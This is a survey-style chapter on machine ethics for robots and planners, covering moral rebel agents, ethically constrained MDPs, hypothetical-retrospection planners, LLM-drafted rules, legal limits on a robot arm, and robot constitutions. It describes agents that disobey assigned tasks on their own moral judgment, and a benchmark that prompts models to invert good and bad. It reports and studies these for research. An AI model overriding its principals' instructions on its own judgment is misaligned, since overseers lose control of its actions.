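The NAO robot that ignored an order so that it could protect a human was a simple case of moral rebellion, which *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) defines as departing from an assigned task for moral reasons. The paper compares five agents in a simulated rescue mission on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with five victims and five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells. A user assigns the agent one victim to pick up within 45 time units and then bring to safety. The agent can carry two people at a time and may notice other victims nearby on the way.

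Each agent ran the same 1,000 random missions twice. In the first version, entering a hazard cell added five time units. In the second, it added no time but still broke a rule. The table gives the results for the second version.

| Agent | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned victims rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
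| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent stops for someone else only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time. Keeping this commitment also saved more people overall, with an average of 1.54 rescued per mission compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. When hazards caused delays, the dutiful agent rescued more people than any other agent.

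Muñoz-Avila and colleagues take this as evidence of the limits of purely utilitarian reasoning, but their utilitarian agent only considers consequences up to the moment of the pickup. It gains 50 points for picking someone up and loses 100 for a death. If the detour means that the assigned victim's deadline will pass ten steps later, the agent doesn't count that death. A utilitarian agent that evaluated the whole plan would often refuse the same detours as the dutiful agent, because they lead to deaths.

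The rule against entering hazards also prevents more rescues than the results with the time penalty suggest. With the penalty, the deontic agent rescued more of its assigned victims than the amoral agent (81.3% against 72.6%) because going round a hazard was often quicker than going through it. Without the penalty, the amoral agent rescued all its assigned victims, while the deontic and dutiful agents still lost almost one in five.

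The two agents probably lost those victims because they left behind people inside the hazard zones, even when the only consequence of going in would have been a broken rule. If the five zones can overlap, they cover about 18% of the grid on average, close to the share of assigned victims that the agents lost. A designer could add an exception for people trapped inside, but the simulation can't show whether that would be wise, because its hazards never injure the agent or anyone it is carrying.

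## Planning when outcomes are uncertain and moral theories disagree

Most of the planners described so far assume that each action has one known result. When actions can turn out in several ways, the robot needs a policy, which gives an action for every state it might end up in. A policy is harder to judge than a plan, because the same policy can have good results on one run and bad results on another.

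### Policies and averages

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Suppose the night robot must switch off a heater in the resident's bedroom and has time for two attempts at a sticking door. A gentle push opens the door silently half the time and otherwise leaves it shut. A hard push always opens it but wakes the resident four times out of five. The robot gains 10 points for getting in and loses 5 for waking her.

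A program solves this by starting from the last attempt. There, a gentle push is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points on average and a hard push 10 − 0.8 × 5 = 6, so the robot should push hard. On the first attempt, a hard push is still worth 6, but a gentle one is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, because the robot can try again if it fails. The best policy is to push gently, then hard if the door is still shut. In general, the value of a state s at time t is

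V(s, t) = the maximum over actions a of: sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′, t + 1)]

where P is the probability of reaching state s′ and R is the reward for doing so.

The 8 points are an average of a 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of 5. Someone who had promised not to wake the resident might care more about the 40% chance. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, objects to averages on broader grounds. If all deaths count equally, averaging makes a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die as bad as one certain death, whether or not anyone agreed to the risk. He also points out that companies seldom defend an accident as an acceptable part of maximising total utility, and instead apologise or blame someone else.

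### Constraints that rule policies out

One way to make an MDP ethical is to add moral penalties to the reward. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) avoids this because small changes to the reward can greatly change behaviour, and because penalties put moral violations on the same scale as minutes of travel. It presents three versions of a framework in which the designer separately specifies an MDP for the task, an ethical context with the morally relevant information, and a moral principle that classifies every policy as moral or immoral. The robot then follows the moral policy that does best at the task.

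| Version | A policy is moral if | Ethical context for a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | It has no chance of entering a forbidden state | Forbids speeding, and optionally also driving at the limit among many pedestrians |
| Prima facie duties | Its expected total penalty for neglected duties stays within a tolerance | A high penalty for careless driving and a low one for needlessly slow driving |
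| Virtue ethics | Every action matches what a moral exemplar did in the same state | Examples of cautious drives, and optionally of drives that avoid highways and places with many students |

Svegliato and colleagues describe these as simplified versions of the theories. The third is especially simple because it copies a good driver's actions without modeling the driver's character or reasons.

To find the best policy, a program uses one variable for each pair of a state and an action. The variable measures how often the robot will take that action in that state. The moral principles become linear constraints on these variables, so standard linear programming can solve the problem. The time needed is polynomial in the number of states, but that number doubles with every true-or-false fact added to the description of a state.

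In the simulations, a car drives across a city where each road has a 20% chance of heavy pedestrian traffic. It can drive at the speed limit, 10 mph below it or 10 mph above it, and its reward depends on driving time. Svegliato and colleagues call the task performance lost to ethical constraints the "price of morality". The table gives this loss on three routes as a percentage of the unconstrained car's value.

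| Constraint | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: speeding | 14.6% | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| Forbidden: speeding, and normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Duties, low tolerance | 16.1% | 16.5% | 24.3% |
| Duties, high tolerance | 7.9% | 7.2% | 18.9% |
| Exemplar: cautious drives | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Exemplar: cautious drives that also avoid highways and students | 40.9% | 94.4% | 30.3% |

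Much of this loss comes from obeying the speed limit, because the unconstrained car always speeds. The stricter set of prohibitions and the cautious exemplar cause the same loss because they leave the same best speeds available. Two theories that philosophers consider very different can therefore lead to the same driving.

The duty-based car uses all the tolerance it is given. With the highest tolerance, it sometimes speeds on the first road when few pedestrians are about, and it drives there at normal speed when there are many. It chooses partly at random, so that its expected penalty just reaches the limit. A designer who meant the tolerance to cover unavoidable lapses would probably be unhappy with this.

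### When the tolerance decides, or no policy passes

A follow-up paper, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021), adds principles that require predictions about other people. Its test case is a car that has right of way where two lanes merge and can either let another car in or carry on. Under the paper's act-utilitarian principle, the car must choose an action whose total value for the other drivers is within a tolerance of the best available. The car always gives way when the tolerance is below 1.8 and never does when it is 3.8 or higher. Between those values, whether it gives way depends on the situation.

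The Golden Rule principle forbids lowering any other driver's prospects by more than a set tolerance. In a variant with a higher risk of accidents, no policy satisfies the principle if the tolerance is below 0.5. At 0.5 and above, the car never gives way. A small change in the tolerance around 0.5 therefore moves the designer from no usable policy to the most assertive one.

Nashed and colleagues consider it a benefit that the Golden Rule can reject every policy, since this gives designers a reason to rethink the system or not use one. That makes sense before deployment, but a robot already in an emergency still has to do something, even if it only stops.

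Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead write the constraint in a logic of obligations, and their agent gradually improves its policy while obeying it. The method reaches a local maximum, so a very different policy might still be better. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a method that returns to a single reward but calculates the smallest moral weight that guarantees the best achievable moral value. The designer no longer has to guess the weight but must still define moral value. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) raises a related objection, that maximising expected reward has little to do with whether a policy is good or right unless the reward is itself a moral one.

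### Looking back from every possible outcome

Hansson proposes hypothetical retrospection as an alternative to averaging. Before deciding, a person imagines each way things could turn out and asks whether, looking back, the decision would still seem morally acceptable given what they knew when they made it. Ideally, the choice is acceptable from all of these viewpoints.

Making a defensible decision is different from avoiding regret. Suppose a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building that never catches fire. The alarm turned out to be useless, but the owner can still defend buying it because a fire was possible at the time. Similarly, someone who declines a risky investment may have decided correctly even if they regret it when the company booms.

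Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this into a program for single actions. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extended it to policies. They use a multi-moral Markov decision process, which has states, actions, probabilities and a time limit like an ordinary MDP, but replaces the single reward with three things:

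- **Moral considerations** specify what information matters, how to combine it when outcomes are uncertain, and which values are better. Utility is a number that the program averages. An absolute ban on stealing is a yes-or-no value, and any chance of theft counts as a yes.
- **Moral theories** use these considerations to compare policies and outcomes.
- **A ranking** puts some theories above others. Theories can share a rank if the people responsible for the robot are unsure which is right.

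For each policy and each history it could produce, the program creates an argument that choosing the policy was right, even though it led to that history. An argument for policy A and history a attacks an argument for policy B and history b, according to a given theory, if two things are true:

1. History a is better than history b.
2. At the start, policy A had better prospects than policy B.

The second condition protects the owner of the unused fire alarm. An attack also fails if a higher-ranked theory prefers policy B. The program then adds up each policy's attacks, weighted by probability, to get its non-acceptability:

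N(policy) = sum over histories of P(history) × number of attacks on its argument

It chooses the policy with the lowest score, so unlike a constraint it always recommends something.

### The case of the lost insulin

Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and more won't arrive for two hours. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying each hour. Each death counts as −10. The program ranks utilitarianism and an absolute ban on stealing equally.

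| Policy | Outcome | Probability | Attacked by utilitarianism | Attacked by the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Both live | 0.16 | No | No |
| Wait | Hal dies | 0.84 | Yes | No |
| Steal | Both live | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| Steal | Only Hal dies | 0.15 | No | Yes |
| Steal | Only Carla dies | 0.15 | No | Yes |
| Steal | Both die | 0.10 | No | Yes |

Stealing the insulin is better on utilitarian grounds, with an expected utility of −5 compared with −8.4 for waiting. Waiting scores 0.84 because Hal might die when stealing could have let both people live. Stealing gets a worse score of 1 because it breaks the ban on stealing in every outcome, so the program selects waiting.

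These scores count each theory at most once per outcome. The printed formula counts every attack separately, which would give stealing a score of 3 because Hal waits in three histories. A designer could then change a policy's score just by dividing another policy's outcomes more finely.

Even with the simpler count, stealing could at best tie with waiting in this set-up. Stealing always scores at least 1, while waiting can't score more than 1 because it violates only one theory's standard. This would hold even if stealing were certain to save a thousand people.

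Kolker and colleagues ran their experiments on a more detailed version with 20 ten-minute steps. Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step without insulin. If he goes to Carla's house, he has a 20% chance of being arrested, and he can leave money while he is there. Carla has a 10% chance of dying at each step once her insulin is gone. The program now treats concern for Hal and concern for Carla as separate theories.

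| Theories | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla, equal rank | Steal | 0.109 | 44.5 |
| Carla ranked above Hal | Wait at home | 0 | 44.7 |
| Hal ranked above Carla | Steal | 0 | 44.0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing, equal rank | Steal | 0.237 | 59.2 |
| The same, but stealing is allowed with compensation | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 | 57.7 |

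(For the last run, the published table ranks Carla below Hal, but the score fits only if they have equal rank.)

By Kolker and colleagues' definitions, the 0.109 has to come from the harm to Carla, although they suggest it comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. No other policy gives Hal better prospects, so concern for him can't produce an attack on stealing.

The plan to steal now wins despite the ban, apparently because Hal seldom lives long enough to steal. The ban adds only the chance that he avoids arrest and survives two steps, which is 0.128 (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4), to the plan's score. Because the score counts only outcomes in which a theft takes place, a plan to steal becomes more acceptable the more likely it is to fail, whereas most people would judge Hal by what he set out to do.

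### Goals, budgets and the search

A robot also has to finish its task. Kolker and colleagues give the example of an investment program that keeps donating to charity until the company is bankrupt. They therefore add goal states and a budget, and compare policies morally only after discarding those whose expected cost exceeds the budget.

The budget can rule out the moral alternative. In the insulin case, each step uses 1 unit of a budget of 18.5, so waiting through all 20 steps would exceed the budget. With the ban on stealing in force, the program then picks a policy that may involve theft and gives it a non-acceptability of 0, which is a perfect score. Presumably every policy within the budget carries some chance of theft, so no theft-free policy remains to support an attack based on the ban. A company could get the same score for its robot by setting the budget too low for honest behaviour.

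The planner works in two stages. In the first, it searches forward from the starting state, using rough estimates to decide which states are worth exploring. It repeatedly updates the values of these states, working from the latest step back to the first, and drops any option that another option matches or beats on every consideration and beats on at least one. In the second stage, it lists the possible histories of each remaining policy, builds the arguments and picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability. If several policies tie, it picks the one with the lowest cost.

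All the runs took between 43.6 and 59.2 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop. The problem has only 286 combinations of state and time, and the search explored 243 of them in the runs without a budget, so the estimates saved little work.

### Three rules, three choices

Instead of counting attacks, a robot can give each theory a weight and choose the option with the highest weighted average moral value across theories, which philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness. Or it can choose the option whose worst outcome under any theory is least bad.

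Suppose a hospital robot has to bring a patient medicine through a busy corridor. It gives equal weight to two moral theories, one based only on the patient's welfare and the other only on harm to bystanders. The robot can wait until the corridor is empty, go now and beep all the way, or go now, fast and silent. The last option gets the medicine there soonest but has a 10% chance of knocking someone over.

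| Option | Patient | Bystanders | Average value | Worst case | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Go and beep | 5 | −1 | **2** | −1 | 2 |
| Go fast and silent | 6 | 0 (90%) or −80 (10%) | −1 | −80 | **0.1** |

Each rule selects a different option, and the policy least open to attack, going fast, is the dangerous one. Beeping scores 2 because it is always slightly worse for the patient than going fast and slightly worse for the bystanders than waiting. Going fast is open to attack only if someone gets hurt, and the score does not depend on how serious the injury is.

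Hansson's own procedure would probably avoid this. If no option is acceptable from every viewpoint, he recommends the one whose worst moral failing in any outcome is least serious. The fast robot's foreseeable one-in-ten risk of injuring someone lying on the floor is much harder to defend than a beep. He also judges the whole course of events, while Kolker and colleagues look only at how each history ends.

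The worst-case rule makes the robot wait even if the chance of a collision is one in a billion. Hansson's rule also uses the worst viewpoint, but the judgement from each viewpoint takes the probabilities into account. Averaging gives the most sensible answer here, but only because someone has decided that a collision is exactly 80 times as bad as a beep.

### Where the numbers come from

Kolker and colleagues chose the probabilities in the insulin case for illustration. A real robot would have to estimate them, and small errors can matter a lot. In their 2023 paper, a university library's program knows that all but one of the students on a course have borrowed a certain book. If it recommends the book to the remaining student the night before a test, her chance of passing rises from 30% to 54%, but there is a 5% chance that the others find out how it used their data.

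If passing is worth 1 and discovery −5, recommending the book has an expected value of 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, just below the 0.30 for keeping quiet, so keeping quiet is fully acceptable. If the chance of discovery is 4.7% instead of 5%, recommending is worth 0.305, and all the attacks change direction. Keeping quiet then has a non-acceptability of 0.7 and recommending has none. The program also accepts verbal estimates such as "almost certainly not", which stands for 7%, give or take 5 percentage points. That range includes both 4.7% and 5%, so the phrase is consistent with either verdict.

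Weights on theories are harder still, because nobody can check them against events. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) start from the share of people who support each theory but argue that the weights should also depend on the situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics will need if a military blockade continues. Because the robot has little time to work out how long the blockade will last, Szabo and Modgil reduce the weight of utilitarianism in evaluating the choice to save the insulin, but not the choice to save the patient.

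If a robot weights moral theories differently for different actions, it can choose an action that every theory rates lower than an alternative. Suppose utilitarianism gives option A 10 points and option B 6, and a rule-based theory gives them 2 and 1. With equal weights, B scores 3.5. If the robot cuts utilitarianism's weight to a tenth of its original value for A only, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, A scores about 2.7, so the robot chooses B. Szabo and Modgil accept this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

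A simpler remedy is to keep the weights fixed and account for the doubt in the forecast. If the blockade has an even chance of ending soon, the insulin is worth about half as much on utilitarian grounds. Because every action is scored with the same weights, an option that both theories prefer can't rank below the alternatives.

Averaging is also prone to fanaticism, where a theory with little support dominates because it assigns enormous values. If a theory with a weight of 1% gives stealing −1,000 and the other, with 99%, gives it +5, the average is about −5. Counting attacks avoids this because each theory counts equally, however large its numbers are. But whoever lists the theories can then give one more influence by splitting it in two. For example, adding a second ban on theft, worded slightly differently, would double the score against Hal.

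### How fast the search grows

The number of histories can double with every step, so a policy with twenty steps can have over a million. Comparing every history of one such policy with every history of another takes about a trillion comparisons. The program merges histories that have the same moral worth, which helps more with yes-or-no bans than with finely graded utilities. A very large number of policies can also survive the first stage, and standard methods for shortening that list may discard the policy with the fewest attacks.

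Constraints on other people's welfare also require a lot of computation, because the program has to predict how each action affects every person in every state. Nashed and colleagues generated policies in under a second for about 100 states and four other drivers, partly because most transitions in their model are impossible. To reduce computation, Kolker and colleagues suggest sampling histories at random or looking only a few steps ahead. For now, they recommend their planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

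## Ethical rules drafted by a language model and given to a planner

Every approach that uses written rules needs someone to supply correct rules and priorities for each setting. Dennis and Perea del Olmo call this the ethical knowledge engineering problem. Kolker and colleagues, for example, had to choose probabilities, moral theories and a ranking for one diabetic and his neighbour, and a robot in another home would need a different set. Even the nine SLEEC rules for one rehabilitation centre took four rounds of revision.

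GenEth was an early attempt to reduce the work by learning priorities from ethicists' judgements, but the ethicists still had to prepare each new domain for it. Language models learn what people consider harmful, rude or unfair from large amounts of text, so they can draft rules for a new domain without this preparation. It remains unclear how good these drafts are and how a robot should use them.

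### Turning ranked rules into costs

An ordinary planner looks for a cheap sequence of actions that reaches a goal and has no place for moral rules. Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru (2021), in *Generating preferred plans with ethical features*, defined a kind of rule that lets a designer rank morally relevant features of a plan. They showed that a program can translate such rules into soft goals in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. A soft goal is something the plan should achieve if that is worth the cost:

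utility of a plan = sum of the utilities of the soft goals it achieves − cost of its actions

Planners don't need special methods to handle soft goals. In *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, Keyder and Geffner (2014) proved that a program can turn any problem with soft goals into one with only ordinary goals and action costs. For each soft goal, the program adds a compulsory goal and two actions that can achieve it at the end of the plan. One has zero cost but is available only if the plan has achieved the soft goal, and the other, used if it hasn't, has a cost equal to the soft goal's value. The lowest-cost plan for the new problem is the best plan for the original. On competition problems, ordinary planners did better with the translated versions than specialised planners did with the originals.

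Suppose a self-driving car is taking a passenger to a hospital. The main road takes 15 minutes, a shortcut along a closed service road takes 5, and each minute costs 1. The designer has two rules:

- **Trespass:** using the closed road is bad (penalty 100).
- **Delay:** if the passenger needs urgent treatment, taking the main road is worse (penalty 1,000).

| Trip | Route | Driving | Trespass | Delay | Total |
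|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Main road | 15 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,015 |
| Urgent | Shortcut | 5 | 100 | 0 | **105** |
| Visiting a friend | Main road | 15 | 0 | 0 | **15** |
| Visiting a friend | Shortcut | 5 | 100 | 0 | 105 |

The car takes the shortcut in an emergency and the main road otherwise. Without the rules, it would take the shortcut both times.

The planner can penalize trespassing at the end of the trip only if a fact such as "the car has used the closed road" stays true after the car leaves that road. Lindner and colleagues' checker needed the same kind of fact to detect temporary harms.

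The size of the penalties also matters. If a designer ranks features from 1 to 5 and uses the ranks as penalties, three violations at level 2 outweigh one at level 5. A strict ranking like Grandi and colleagues' needs penalties that grow faster. With nine rules that each count once, penalties of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are enough, provided the designer scales them all up until the smallest exceeds any possible saving in driving time. The planner runs with either set of numbers, so it is easy to overlook that choosing between them means choosing between two moral outlooks.

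### From principles to a plan

In December 2025, Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025), in *Principles2Plan*, presented a prototype in which a language model drafts the rules and a person corrects them. It works as follows:

1. The user uploads two PDDL files, one with the available actions and one with the specific problem. The user also describes the starting state, adds any assumptions and names some general principles, such as beneficence or privacy.
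2. The language model writes rules in English for that situation, explains why it generated each one, and attaches positive or negative ethical features to them. Dishonesty, for example, is a negative feature.
3. The user adds, deletes and edits rules, then gives each feature a level of importance from 1 to 5.
4. The language model turns the rules into PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL, and the user checks the code against the English version.
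5. A conventional program converts the code into action costs. Fast Downward, a standard planner, then returns a plan, which appears next to the plan it finds without the rules.

The language model never chooses an action. Once the user has approved the code, everything that follows is ordinary planning.

Zhong and colleagues explain why principles need context with the example of a car taking an unauthorised shortcut, which may be justified if the passenger needs urgent medical attention but would be wrong on a leisure trip. They don't give the rules or plans that their system produces for this example. The prototype comes with ready-made problems about autonomous vehicles, elderly care, and firefighting and rescue.

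Zhong and colleagues report no user study. The only figures come from tests of the underlying method, which they describe in *Generation of Ethical Rules Using Large Language Models* (2026). Across nine scenarios in the same three areas, the generated rules had an average Sentence-BERT similarity of 0.82, and code generation succeeded in 82.2% of cases with minimal manual edits. The tests used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which is old by late 2026, so a current model would probably do better.

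Sentence-BERT is a neural network that estimates how close two sentences are in meaning. It is a weak test of moral rules because a rule and its opposite, such as "wake the resident for her dose" and "don't wake the resident for her dose", share a topic and nearly all their words. Neither figure measures whether the rules were right, whether a reviewer would catch the wrong ones, or whether the final plans were more ethical.

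Errors in the drafted rules may be hard for the reviewer to spot. Suppose the model leaves the words "if the passenger needs urgent treatment" out of the delay rule. On a visit to a friend, the main road now has a cost of 1,015 and the shortcut 105, so the car trespasses without good reason. The planner without rules also picks the shortcut, so the screen shows two identical plans, and the user may conclude that the rules made no difference to this trip. A missing rule is even harder to notice, because there is no text to correct.

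Reviewers also need to know PDDL. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the intended experts, such as people who work in elderly care, are unlikely to know it, and that the current prototype may need more human intervention. With this system, people check rules instead of writing them, but nobody has measured how much effort that saves.

### Laws as limits on a robot arm

When a rule is encoded as a cost, the robot will break it whenever obeying has a higher cost. A designer can instead remove forbidden actions from the search. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*. They wrote the laws themselves, without a language model, in defeasible deontic logic, the same kind of logic used to supervise Pac-Man.

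A simulated robot arm had to push a 9-centimetre cube across a grid of nine cells to the opposite side. The law barred the cube from the centre cell. A yellow sign obliged the robot to take the cube to a checkpoint first, after which the sign turned green and the cube could enter the centre. If the cube had already passed through the centre, the sign turned red instead and the robot had to stop. If the cube ended up in the centre illegally, the robot had to move it out.

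The robot's only inputs were a camera image and its own joint positions. A learned world model predicted the result of each possible push, and small programs called probes estimated the cube's position from that prediction. The legal reasoner then determined which pushes were illegal. Three versions of the robot used the reasoner's conclusions in different ways, and each version completed 400 runs.

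| Treatment of illegal pushes | Reached the goal | Obeyed the centre-cell ban (whole cube) | Obeyed the ban (cube's midpoint only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored them | 99.8% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Charged a penalty | 95.8% | 44.8% | 55.7% |
| Discarded them | 66.2% | 65.5% | 94.8% |

The penalty equalled half a cell's progress towards the goal, so the robot entered the centre whenever doing so gained it more than that. Waldner and colleagues report only this penalty, and a larger one might have brought the second robot closer to the third.

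The third robot discarded every push it expected to be illegal, but it still broke the law in about a third of its runs, mostly because of perception errors. The predicted position was off by 3.1 centimetres on average and by 19 centimetres or more, which is wider than a cell, in the worst 1% of pushes. When the robot used the cube's true position, it obeyed the law in 93% of runs. Errors also created false duties. In 68 of the 129 cases where the robot was required to get the cube out of the centre, the cube wasn't there.

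Adding a 4-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised the robot's overall compliance from 64.7% to 88.7%. The robot also reached its goal more often, which makes sense because breaking the law earned it a red sign and it had to stop. The low success rate in the table is therefore partly due to bad estimates, and obeying the law doesn't necessarily reduce success that much.

The last two columns show that compliance also depends on how a violation is measured. They cover the same runs, but one counts any corner of the cube in the centre cell as a violation, while the other counts only the cube's midpoint, and only where the cube comes to rest. Compliance is 97.8% under the second measure, 32 percentage points higher than under the first. An engineer had to choose what "Keep out of the centre cell" meant, even though it seems about as clear as a law can be. Waldner and colleagues suggest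 that lawmakers publish each rule with the measurement they had in mind.

The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning each push took 12.5 seconds. The program also logged the rule and facts behind every verdict, and Waldner and colleagues used these logs to separate errors of perception from errors of law.

### Constitutions for robots

A robot constitution is a list of rules written in English instead of a formal language. It goes at the start of a language model's prompt, and the model judges whether an instruction violates the rules. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had models write such rules from examples of what could go wrong. For each photograph of an ordinary home or office, a model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added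 it to the picture. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene and a rule against the bad ones, for example never to point a running chainsaw at a living being. Another step merged many such rules into a constitution.

A model then amended the constitutions over several rounds. In each round, it looked for a situation in which a rule in the latest version gave the wrong result, and rewrote the rule to handle it. Asimov's first law, for instance, could stop a robot surgeon from operating, because surgery injures the patient. An amendment required the robot to minimise harm instead.

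Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions by how often the model's verdicts matched people's. They ran each test twice, once normally and once with a prompt telling the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution. Here are some of the results.

| Constitution | Length (characters) | Normal | Good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
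| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| "Good person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the last row's two scores. In normal use, a model with that constitution scored only about 4 points higher than one without a constitution. Part of this gain may come from the wording of the test, since the model without a constitution was asked a vaguer question about whether the instruction was undesirable. A short appeal to what a good person would do scored slightly higher.

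Long constitutions helped much more when the model's own values were unreliable. Unlike "be a good person", a rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" means the same thing whatever the model considers good. But a constitution of 297,982 characters is about as long as a short novel, and few people would check it line by line. The version with 32 rules is nearly as good and 24 times shorter.

Amendment raised one generated constitution's average from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds of it made Asimov's laws worse in both tests. Still, the search for counterexamples addresses a weakness in Principles2Plan, where the user has to notice missing exceptions without help. A model could look for a trip on which the delay rule gives an absurd result, and the planner could confirm the result by computing the plan.

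Written rules can also make a model's judgments less sensible. In a live demonstration, the model correctly rejected using a knife on a hand, but it also rejected cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items.

Physical limits were harder for models than obvious dangers. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave the leading models of September 2025 descriptions of accidents based on hospital reports. The three best identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. In another test, the models received a picture and a limit, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and had to point to the objects the robot could handle. They broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller models, which can run on a robot without a network connection, generally did worse, though all of them improved with more time to reason.

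With a formal rule, a planner would never lift an object over 20 kilograms if its files listed the correct weights. But a person or a program has to estimate those weights from the picture, and the rule wouldn't prevent errors in the estimates.

### Whether a robot still needs a formal layer

By late 2026, language models could do the planning themselves. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes two Google DeepMind models released in July. One observes the room, talks to people and plans tasks that last several minutes, and the other turns each step into movements. The planning model is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). In one of Parada's examples, a humanoid robot told to put a watering can into a bin on the bottom shelf walks to a table, picks up the can, carries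 it to the shelves and puts it in the right place. The robots still need to move faster.

The main argument against a formal layer is that a robot like this doesn't need PDDL files to work out that it shouldn't wake people at night. One of Jindal and colleagues' cases comes from a report of a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. A language model can recognise the danger and work out why telling the grandmother would help, even if no designer anticipated the situation. A planner whose files contain no fact about pills in children's mouths will carry on with the dishes, and it will have broken no rule. Most of a household robot's moral problems are probably ones its designers didn't anticipate.

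Supporters of a formal layer point out that a model can know a rule without reliably following it, as the results on lifting limits show. Those results are more than a year old, and Parada calls the July planning model Google DeepMind's safest so far at following safety constraints. The company's new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether such a model refuses unsafe actions and requests human help when it is unsure, but the announcement gives no scores. Even a good score would be an average over test cases, whereas a planner that discards forbidden actions never chooses one it has classified as forbidden, and a person can read the list of what it discards.

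*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model's behaviour without certifying the whole system or settling what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site. A hospital robot can't work out from general knowledge which ward has banned visitors this week, for example, but a written rule can specify it.

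The two kinds of system can work together. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach to safety in which a language model reasons about dangers, and conventional low-level systems prevent collisions. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes a similar division for moral rules. One module uses explicit rules to work out which kinds of action are permissible, another picks the most useful permissible action, and a guard checks the choice before the system acts. In the paper's example, an AI therapist has a message containing a patient's exact location. A rule requires it to protect private information, so it may do nothing if it has no permissible way to use the message.

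Such a layer suits a short list of serious prohibitions that a robot can check with dependable sensors, such as never entering a locked pharmacy. It adds much less when the facts its rules rely on are hard to judge. For example, the AI therapist's guard can keep the patient's location private only if some other part of the system has recognised that "the park" is where the patient will be.

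## One robot errand in each framework: what can be expressed and at what computing cost

A hospital robot is delivering blood when it finds a person in its way. It can ask them to move, which makes the delivery late, or sound its horn, which annoys them and is dangerous near the operating theatre. These two plans differ on three values.

| Plan | Safe (s) | Not annoying (n) | On time (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
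| Ask | Yes | Yes | No |
| Horn, far from the theatre | Yes | No | Yes |
| Horn, near the theatre | No | No | Yes |

### Ranking values or adding them up

For a routine delivery, Grandi and colleagues rank safety first, courtesy second and punctuality third, so the robot asks rather than sounding its horn. A weighted sum that gives these values 4, 2 and 1 points leads to the same choice, because asking scores 6, while sounding the horn scores 5 far from the theatre and 1 near it.

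These weights always give the same result as the strict ranking because each is larger than all the smaller ones combined. For an urgent delivery, the designer can swap the weights of courtesy and punctuality. The horn then scores higher far from the theatre (6 to 5) and lower near it (2 to 5).

Ranking single values is therefore easier to read than weighting them, but weights can express everything such a ranking can. They can also express preferences that no strict ranking of the three values can. For example, with weights of 3, 2 and 2, safety outweighs courtesy or punctuality alone, but the two together outweigh safety.

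Like penalties for broken rules, weights can reproduce tiers in which the robot counts satisfied values, but the weights grow quickly. With thirty values in strict order, the top weight is over 500 million. Beyond 53 values, the standard computer format for decimal numbers may round the totals, so the least important values may no longer affect the robot's choice.

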